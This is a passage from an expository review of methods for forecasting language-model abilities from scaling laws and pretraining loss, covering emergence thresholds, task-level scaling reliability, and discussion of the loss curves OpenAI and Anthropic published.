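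They measured scale by pretraining loss, since models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters performed about equally on a task when their losses were equal. They then described the score as flat up to a certain point and rising in a straight line after it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance and A is the slope of the rise. E is the point of emergence, the loss that a model must get below before its score begins to climb. More finetuning examples raise E, so that weaker models qualify. Snell and colleagues found that the shift follows

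E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Suppose for simplicity that α is 1. If scores start to rise at a loss of 2.10 after finetuning on 6,000 examples and at 2.00 after 600, each tenfold cut in data lowers E by 0.10. Two more cuts bring D down to 6, about the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, and E down to 1.80. That is the forecast for the model without finetuning. Setting D to zero would not work, because zero has no logarithm. The smallest sets of a few hundred examples matter most to the fit, since they are closest to the target.

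Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, whose few-shot scores were still trivial, and checked its predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which acquired the abilities. To find how early a forecast could succeed, they left out more and more of the later checkpoints.

| Test | Task | Farthest successful forecast, in compute |
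|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | School math word problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times ahead |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss at the point of emergence. Using all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the method succeeded on all four tests. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between an earlier and a later success, so the results were less orderly than the table suggests. The results being forecast were already known, because the larger models existed, but their scores were not used in the fit.

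An error of 0.1 in loss can matter a great deal in practice. Snell and colleagues made one forecast with no known answer, for APPS, a difficult coding test on which Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 percent of problems. They finetuned three Llama 2 models and predicted that emergence would occur at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest one. This corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 would be two thirds of that 0.15 gap. Meta never released a Llama 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters, so the forecast remains untested.

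### Later forecasts for math and code

HumanEval, GSM8K and APPS are generative tests, in which a model writes out a solution instead of choosing among options. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well OpenAI's power law holds for public models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. It measures pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass-at-10,000 of 63 percent, so a large k makes weak abilities visible, as PassUntil does.

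Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a version of the law with a floor to Pythia checkpoints trained with less compute, then used it to predict the pass rate of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. At k = 1 and k = 100, the forecast became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. At k = 10,000, the factor was about 30. For the two smaller values of k, the error in the negative log pass rate then leveled off at about 10 percent. If the true pass rate is 2 percent, that error puts the forecast between 1.4 and 3 percent.

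This extrapolation is much shorter than the thousandfold one that OpenAI reported. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales and removed the problems that would have been hardest to forecast, and both choices probably helped its forecast.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested nearly the same formula on the ordinary average score. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. However, they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. It therefore describes how an ability grows once it is visible, and is little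 help when every available model still scores near chance.

Another group of methods relies on the fact that a small model can often predict the text of a solution it could not have written. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) took worked solutions from a leading model and measured how well a 1-billion-parameter model predicts their text, giving more weight to tokens the leading model was confident about. This measure improved smoothly, while the small model's accuracy on competition math drifted down with more training. Larger models improved, so the small model's accuracy was useless as a guide to theirs.

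Koh and colleagues used this method to estimate the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same amounts of text, and were off by about 1.4 and 1.5 points on average over six benchmarks. These estimates were only partly forecasts, because the large model had to be trained first. Its own scores at other stages of training were used to learn the relation between the two models. The method is better suited to comparing sets of training data. When they applied the relation to a new data set and a 7-billion-parameter model, the estimates were within 1.5 points on four benchmarks and 9.7 points off on the fifth.

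They also compared their measure with the accuracy of small models finetuned at each checkpoint, an idea from Snell's work, and found an average error of 5.1 points. This comparison doesn't refute the emergence law, because it leaves out the step of varying the amount of finetuning data and extrapolating down to a few examples.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a model's accuracy from earlier checkpoints in the same training run. Its proxy metrics are calculated from the model's predictions on expert solutions, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. Using checkpoints up to step 80,000 of a 7-billion-parameter model, Patel and colleagues predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4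 points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from general loss and 5.5 from compute. On one benchmark, the proxy-based prediction was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute alone was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the same curves hold across model sizes, or that this kind of accuracy forecast works on hard reasoning tests.

Meta extrapolated much further on one multiple-choice test, ARC Challenge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a forecast of the flagship model's score across four orders of magnitude of compute that was only slightly too low. Meta's researchers first extrapolated the log probability of the right answers from small runs, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They fitted that curve to both the small runs and the larger Llama 2 models, which gave them direct evidence of how accuracy behaves in stronger models.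 A developer at the frontier may lack such evidence.

### What a forecaster has to know beforehand

All of these methods need an ability that someone has already named and written a test for, and most need more than that. Repeated sampling requires an automatic way to check answers, because 100,000 attempts are too many to grade by hand. Finetuning requires solved examples, and the measures that track worked solutions require an expert or a stronger model to write them. If no existing model can do the task, people have to supply the examples and solutions.

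The pass-rate methods also assume that small models already have the ability in a weak form. If every small model fails a test completely, these methods have nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI required at least one success from every model, and 100,000 attempts, Hu's limit, are too few to distinguish a true pass rate of one in a billion from zero.

Snell's method can start from models at chance, but its formula always includes a rise in score at some loss E, so a fit can return a value for E even if the ability never appears. The scaling law for loss offers a partial check. If the forecast E is below the lowest loss that law allows, more scaling with the same data will not produce the ability. If E is close to that limit, a small error in E could change the forecast from saying that a somewhat larger model will have the ability to saying that no model will.

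A forecast also assumes that the large model will be a scaled-up version of the small ones. Developers often change the training data between generations. For example, OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites findings that post-training leads to large differences among models with similar pretraining compute. A forecast for the pretrained model can therefore be correct and still understate what the released product can do.

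These requirements are easier to meet for some safety forecasts than for others. Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities is a fairly good candidate for forecasting, because researchers can build a test from known flaws and a program can check whether an exploit works. Deception, which Snell and colleagues list among the abilities policymakers need to anticipate, has no comparable check. They also warn that finetuning on one task may be less informative about AI agents, whose work combines many skills.

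## A check of 46 tasks for predictable scaling

Forecasts like the one for GPT-4's coding score show that some tasks are predictable, but they don't show how many, because researchers choose which tests to forecast and often leave out those that look erratic in small models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) estimated the share using 46 tasks that another group had already run on a large set of models. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved in the regular way that the usual forecasting formulas require.

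### The original forecasts

The models came from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text collections called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They wanted to predict test scores from validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. The average error rate on a set of tasks followed a simple curve:

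error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the validation loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. For models trained on RedPajama, ε was 0.857, k was 2.21 and γ was 0.715. A model with a loss of 3.5 should then get about 68 percent of questions wrong, one with a loss of 3.0 about 60 percent, and one with a loss of 2.5 about 49 percent.

Gadre and colleagues used this curve to predict the error rate of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. Averaged over 17 tasks, the predictions were off by between 0.05 and 2.94 percent of the true error rate, depending on the training text. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, they were off by 26 to 82 percent. An average can still be accurate because overestimates and underestimates cancel.

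The selection of the 17 tasks was also favorable, because Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points above chance. This excluded the other 29 tasks. They left forecasts for individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues examined each of the 46 tasks separately.

### Regular and irregular scaling

Lourie and colleagues call scaling regular if the score and the loss lie close to a straight line after a suitable transformation of each:

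f(score) = a × g(loss) + b

The functions f and g must keep the models in order, as a logarithm or an exponential does. Gadre's curve has this form. If one pair of constants a and b fits every model size, a forecaster can fit the line to small models and extend it. The 28 tasks without such a line fall into five groups. The scores below are invented, for a test on which guessing gets 25 percent:

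| Type | Scores of five models, from highest loss to lowest (%) |
|---|---|
| Regular | 30, 34, 39, 45, 52 |
| Inverse: scores fall as models improve | 40, 37, 34, 31, 28 |
| Nonmonotonic: the trend changes direction | 30, 36, 33, 29, 38 |
| Noisy: scores rise overall but scatter widely | 28, 39, 31, 45, 40 |
| Trendless: no visible relation to loss | 25, 26, 24, 25, 26 |
| Breakthrough: flat, then a steep rise | 25, 25, 26, 48, 70 |

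In Gadre's results, for example, error on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell along the expected curve. MathQA scores stayed around chance, and a BIG-bench task on computer science algorithms improved in a step. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the trend changed direction.

Breakthrough scaling is the closest match to emergence over scale, but trends that change direction are just as hard to forecast. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the contest that included hindsight neglect, describes 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. On some of these tasks, performance began to improve in still larger models, while on others it rose first and then fell.

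### How a trend can change with the setup

Even a regular trend may hold only for one combination of training text, validation text and test. Lourie and colleagues give examples for each part of the setup.

Models with the same loss can perform differently on a task if they were pretrained on different data. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama reached good scores at a higher C4 loss than models trained on C4. A curve fitted to one group would give wrong forecasts of the other group's scores.

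Changing the validation data can reverse that comparison. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead of on C4, the C4-trained models appeared to be ahead on CoQA, although the models and their CoQA scores had not changed. This is probably because C4 contains very little code, so models trained on it predict code badly, which raises their measured loss without making them worse at conversation.

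CommonsenseQA illustrates the possible effect of task format. Its trend changed direction in Gadre's data but was regular in DataDecide, which used more answer choices. The two projects also used different prompts and model designs, so the number of choices may not be the only cause of the difference.

The range of models tested can affect whether a trend appears. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless across 200 DataDecide checkpoints with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but showed a trend across Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks shared by the two projects and highlight three on which the trends differed.

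### What the 39 percent measures

BoolQ also points to the result's main weakness, the small size of the models. By the 6ND formula, the largest run used about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The GPT-3 family needed about 40 times as much compute to beat chance on MMLU, and about three times as much on three-digit arithmetic. Thresholds vary between families, but a task that needs anything like this much compute could not have shown a clear trend in Gadre's models, so "trendless" means that no trend was visible in this range.

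That weakens the 39 percent more as a claim about the tasks than as a claim about forecasting, since someone who has only models of this size still has no trend to extend. Low scores also don't explain every irregular case. CommonsenseQA and the algorithms task both passed Gadre's filter, so at least one 154-million-parameter model already scored well above chance on each.

Some of the irregularity may come from small tests. Two of the 46 tasks have only 32 questions. If models guessed on a four-option test of that length, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with less than half a point on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found the same problem. Getting five fewer questions right lowers the score by 25 points on a subtask with 20 questions, but by only 0.45 points on one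 with 1,109. Overall scores in that study mostly rose with model size, but scores on some subtasks fell in every model family and on every benchmark.

The 39 percent figure also depends on what counts as regular. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and give no numerical cutoff for a close fit. They put S-shaped curves in the breakthrough group because such curves are hard to extrapolate from the flat part. Meta successfully used an S-shaped curve to forecast performance on ARC Challenge, though with help from stronger models. Counting S-shaped curves as regular would raise the share. It would not help predict trends that reverse when the setup changes, because, as Lourie and colleagues point out, a new formula cannot remove such a qualitative change.

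The 46 tasks are not a random sample of abilities. MMLU and HellaSwag each appear twice, with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. Thirty-one tasks are multiple-choice, the format that Schaeffer and colleagues found hard to forecast. Another problem is that one task, SIQA, had incorrect answer labels in the software that Gadre and colleagues used. Lourie and colleagues say they excluded SIQA from their analyses, but their 18 regular and 28 irregular tasks add up to all 46.

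### Forecasting the best attainable score

Two projects from 2026 try to make task scores more predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* forecasts the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than a typical model's score. It covers models after post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason better. The researchers used about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and tested about 2,400 more.

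For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

attainable score = y₀ + A / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀C)))

C is pretraining compute, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Because b is never negative, the curve can't fall as compute increases. The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until about 98 percent of models lie under it. The researchers chose this level over the single best score because one lucky or contaminated model can set a record. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 54 percent on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and 83 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

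To test the curves, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked whether 98 percent of the next period's models fell below it. On four of the six tests, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98. Over all six, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. These are errors in the share of models under the curve, not in the predicted score. Because only 2 percent of models should lie above the curve, an error of 2 points could mean that twice as many do.

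The main failure was MATH Level 5, where newer models kept exceeding the old curve. In a related analysis by model size, the estimated attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on this test rose from 3 percent for the earliest models to 94 percent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Model size could not have predicted the gain in math, because the comparison was between models of the same size. Better training methods are the likely cause, and the researchers acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the attainable score at fixed compute. Their method would detect this only after too many new models had scored above the curve.

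The tests across periods were also limited to amounts of compute that both periods covered. The researchers chose this limit to avoid extrapolating, so these tests did not check a curve at any scale larger than those it had been fitted to. They therefore provide evidence about how long a curve stays valid, but not about whether it can predict an ability that first appears in a larger model.

### Learning to forecast from past training runs

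The 46-task study's three authors also worked on the second project, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Instead of choosing a formula, they and their colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast scores. It takes a model's accuracy on a task so far, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. A usual scaling law reduces those probabilities to one average loss. NeuNeu predicts a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point in the run.

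Its training data came from 144 DataDecide runs, with six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of text. With 66 tasks per run, this gave 9,504 accuracy curves to learn from. In the tests, NeuNeu used the first 20 percent of a new run to forecast the rest. The new runs included:

- a different random seed;
- a text collection left out of training;
- Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters;
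- OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which is only partly a transformer.

NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Logistic curves, which are S-curves fitted separately to each task, were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves. Its ranges were fairly reliable: those meant to contain 80 percent of later scores contained 77.6 percent.

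In another test, the researchers left 13 randomly chosen tasks out of NeuNeu's training, and its error on them was slightly lower than on the others. This result is less impressive because most of the 13 probably had the same format as dozens of tasks that NeuNeu had trained on. Of the 66 tasks, 57 are individual subjects of MMLU and the other nine are separate tests such as HellaSwag, so a random choice of 13 would include about 11 MMLU subjects.

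A version of NeuNeu that used only earlier accuracies, without token probabilities, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement over logistic curves. This approach works well when a score has already started to move. If accuracy is still at chance after the first 20 percent of a run, its history contains little information about a later jump, and the forecast has to rely on token probabilities or patterns from other runs.

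Hu and colleagues did not report separate results for tasks that jumped after the first 20 percent, and their average error could easily hide a failure on those tasks. If accuracy on one task stayed at 25 percent until the last tenth of the forecast period and then rose to 60 percent, a forecast of 25 percent throughout would miss the jump, but its average error on that task would be only 3.5 points. Over 66 tasks, this would add about 0.05 points to the overall error. A proper test would select the runs that were still at chance when the forecast began, and measure how often NeuNeu predicted a jump that happened and how often it predicted one that didn't.

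## OpenAI's loss curve and forecasting abilities from loss

While a model's score on a task stays at chance, forecasters have almost no trend to extrapolate. Pretraining loss keeps falling, so several research groups have looked for a direct relation between loss and abilities. If each ability appeared at a fixed loss, a forecaster who knew that loss could use a scaling law to estimate the model size and training needed to reach it. The evidence for such a relation is good among models pretrained on the same data, but weaker for models that differ in pretraining data or post-training, and most models in use differ in both.

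### Equal loss, equal scores

Neither size nor training compute reliably predicts which model will perform better. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less training compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

Even models trained on the same data can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute. The Hoffmann formula, with its published constants, predicts a loss of about 2.13 for both a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 6-billion-parameter model trained on about 320 billion. The smaller model takes 2.4 times as much compute to train. If loss determines abilities, the two should perform alike.

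Du and colleagues tested this by pretraining more than 30 models with the same tokenizer and architecture on one mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran it on 12 tests, which covered six kinds of task in both languages, from trivia and reading comprehension to exams and math word problems. When they plotted score against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve for each test.

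Checkpoints from the middle of a run can mislead because developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of training, which lowers the loss further. A model stopped halfway therefore differs from one whose training was planned to be half as long. To account for this, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, using a learning rate schedule set for each run's length. The results for these models also fell largely on shared curves.

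The pattern held in models trained by other groups. The researchers took losses and scores for four LLaMA models from the charts in Meta's paper, and most points followed one trend. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which scored worse than smaller models with the same loss during the first tenth of its training. The early points in the charts may have been smoothed, but nobody outside Meta could confirm this without the model checkpoints.

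### The loss at which scores leave chance

On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four.

Du and colleagues suspect that scores on the four tests stayed flat at first because these tests are harder. The reading test RACE also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but scores on it improved from the beginning, so the format doesn't explain the flat stretch.

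They propose redefining emergence in terms of loss. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With chance performance set to zero, the score is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls. This resembles the bent line that Snell and colleagues fitted, except that f need not be straight. Combined with a scaling law for loss, it also accounts for emergence over model size. If the number of training tokens is fixed, a model must have at least enough parameters to bring its loss below η.

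A small error in η causes a large error in the predicted model size. Under Kaplan's power law, where loss falls as N^(−0.076), a model needs about 1.8 times as many parameters to reach a loss of 2.1 as to reach 2.2. If the loss has a floor, as in the Hoffmann formula, the factor can be much larger.

All-or-nothing scoring could still have produced the thresholds, so Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score was already improving before then, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always gives option A a probability of 70 percent and the other three 10 percent each has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it gives every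 option 25 percent instead, the score falls to 0.75, even though it is still guessing. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

This is good evidence that scoring didn't create the threshold on the two exam tests. The researchers did not report the same check for GSM8K, which gives credit only for exactly right answers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later found that GSM8K pass rates follow a fairly smooth law even where they are very low, so the scoring may partly explain the flat stretch on that test.

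Du and colleagues also found the threshold of 2.2 using models that had already crossed it. No one could have calculated it from the flat scores at higher losses. They add that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

### The same data

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the relation between loss and abilities "perplexity-capability correspondence" and write that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities. Their main evidence is a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the correspondence holds across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This result is stronger than Du's, because Du's models shared a tokenizer and an architecture. Lourie and colleagues use the correspondence as a working assumption, so they can judge a change in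 model design by its effect on loss alone.

This paper and the study that found regular scaling on only 39 percent of tasks have the same lead author, and their claims are compatible. Correspondence means that models with equal losses get about equal scores, so they all follow one curve. That curve can be flat, jump or turn downward. Someone who has tested a model with a loss of 2.0 can therefore predict how another model with that loss will perform, but may not be able to predict performance at a loss of 1.8.

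The condition about data is strict. Models with equal losses scored differently on CoQA when their training text differed, and developers change their data with nearly every new model.

Loss also has less of an advantage over compute within a single training run, because loss falls as compute rises and the two provide much the same information. When Patel and colleagues predicted later checkpoints from earlier ones, general loss worked slightly less well than compute. The case for using loss is strongest when comparing models that combine size and training length in different ways.

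### How step-like skills produce a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest how loss can fall smoothly while abilities arrive in jumps. They suppose that a network learns separate pieces, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it first learns the pieces that help with the most tokens. If the share of tokens that need the kth piece is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then the part of the loss that training can remove falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of pieces learned. This matches the power-law form that researchers find in real models.

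For example, suppose α is 1, so that the kth piece matters for about 0.61/k² of all tokens. Each token needs exactly one piece. The loss on a token is 3 if the model lacks that piece and 1 if it has it.

| Pieces learned | Tokens whose piece is missing | Average loss | Drop in average loss from the latest piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.78 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.12 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.012 | 0.00012 |
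| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.0012 | 0.0000012 |

From the second row on, learning ten times as many pieces brings the average loss about ten times closer to its floor of 1. A chart of the average would show a smooth curve that doesn't reveal when the hundredth piece is learned, even though the loss on tokens that need that piece falls from 3 to 1 at once. Real language models improve much more slowly. Kaplan's law has an exponent of 0.076, which would imply a very long list of rare pieces, each contributing a tiny part of the total.

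Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect with small networks trained on many artificial tasks of different frequencies. Each task's loss dropped abruptly, but the average loss followed a power law. In Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at a particular model size, while on others it fell gradually, perhaps because those tokens depend on several pieces. They also grouped tokens by how each would change the model's parameters in training. The tokens in one group continued numbered sequences, and those in another were line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Michaud and colleagues describe the match with language models as tentative, since nobody knows what the true pieces are.

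The theory would explain why loss corresponds to particular abilities only when the training data are fixed. If models learn the pieces in order of frequency, a model's average loss determines how many pieces it has learned, and therefore which ones. Different training data change the frequencies and therefore the order, so two models can have the same loss but different abilities. But the theory isn't enough to predict the loss at which a new ability will appear. A forecaster would have to know how often the ability's pieces are useful in the training text, and those pieces are unknown for an ability that no model yet has.

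Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps within single training runs. A training step moves all the parameters at once, and its effect on an example's loss is the sum of the effects of moving in many directions. Their method, POLCA, separates these contributions and groups examples whose losses change in similar ways at similar times. This can distinguish two skills that help with the same example but develop at different stages. In tests on arithmetic and ordinary language, the method found groups that improved suddenly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth. Some of these groups corresponded to recognizable skills.

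A developer could use a method like this for monitoring, to notice a new skill soon after it appears. The method relies on changes in the loss that have already happened, so predicting the next one would need further theory. One candidate, from experiments on repeated Pythia runs, is that models learn attention patterns slowly.

### OpenAI's disclosure

Developers of leading models have usually kept their loss figures secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the predictor's quality is therefore the best guide to progress.

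The post charts log-perplexity, the same quantity as pretraining loss, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model after pretraining, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts each value to e^(−loss), the typical probability the model gave the correct next token.

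| Point on the curve | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

These improvements, though they look small for such different models, compound over longer stretches of text, just as p^L magnifies a change in p. The model at 0.76 assigns a typical run of ten tokens about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

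Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the curve with a colleague at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models by release date, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

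According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR has since put the recent fall at between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend. At 0.156 a year, moving from 0.76 to the next threshold, 0.70, would take about five months. If the old rate is 0.022 a year and the ratio is between four and ten, it would take three to eight months. At the old rate, it would take nearly three years.

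This is also a trend over time rather than a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A developer that doubles its compute can estimate the effect from a scaling law, but it has to guess the effect of the next improvement in methods.

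Whether the break will last depends partly on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep line is partly a one-time catch-up, and extending it would forecast losses that are too low.

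Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. The company published its loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies measured loss on different data, so METR warns against comparing the two curves directly. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, in which case loss might fall even faster than the steep line.

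### Predicting the loss is only half the forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about advanced AI, responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Predicting that a model will reach a loss of 0.76 is, as his remark implies, a different problem from predicting that a model at that loss will produce new mathematics.

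Researchers know how to approach the first problem, but fitting the simple formulas takes care. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law because results from poorly tuned small models varied too much. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit compound when forecasters extrapolate to larger scales.

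The second problem has only partial solutions. OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's coding performance before training it, so it is possible to forecast scores on a known test. Snell and colleagues could predict the loss at which some abilities would appear, but they counted a prediction as successful if it was off by up to 0.1. On OpenAI's curve, the losses of GPT-4 and the model with the new mathematics differ by only about 0.15. The two sets of losses were measured on different text, so the comparison is loose, but a forecast for OpenAI's curve would probably need a much smaller error to be useful.

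Yudkowsky is right to criticize the idea that a smooth loss curve makes abilities predictable, because the figure of 0.76 gained significance only after the mathematical ability had appeared. His remark is a little unfair to outside forecasters, who had never seen OpenAI's losses and so couldn't use them to make predictions.

Pachocki predicted "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI published the prediction before announcing results from a model at that level. But the phrase could describe almost any impressive result. To make the forecast testable, OpenAI would have to name a task and a score, such as the share of a fixed list of unsolved problems that a model will solve, and say what result would count as a failure. The forecast also has little basis in the published data, because two or three past associations between a loss and an achievement cannot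 establish how far apart in loss such achievements usually are.

### Whether the curve measures general progress

The first objection to OpenAI's numbers concerns the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose one tokenizer divides a piece of code into 100 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 91. If another tokenizer divides the same code into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have an average loss of 91/90, or about 1.01, and will look worse than GPT-3.5 only because the units changed.

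Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If OpenAI didn't do something like this, the chart may understate its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The trend before 2026 would then look too flat, and the later acceleration too large. But a change in 2024 could not by itself explain a steeper fall among models released in 2026.

OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Testing every model on the same text helps, because an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together, but the curve could still be distorted if some newer models have trained on code that happens to resemble the test set more closely. OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt by reporting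 the uncertainty of each point and repeating the measurement on other text.

Code is a narrow basis for measuring general intelligence. Ord also points out that recent models train more heavily on code, so they could improve on this test without improving as much elsewhere. The best available check comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found strong correlations between the losses of 19 base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, although correlations between individual data sets were sometimes weaker. All the text dated from after the models' training data, so they could not have memorized it. The strong correlations make it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects only a change in the amount of code, but OpenAI's models could differ from the open ones.

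### Gains that come after pretraining

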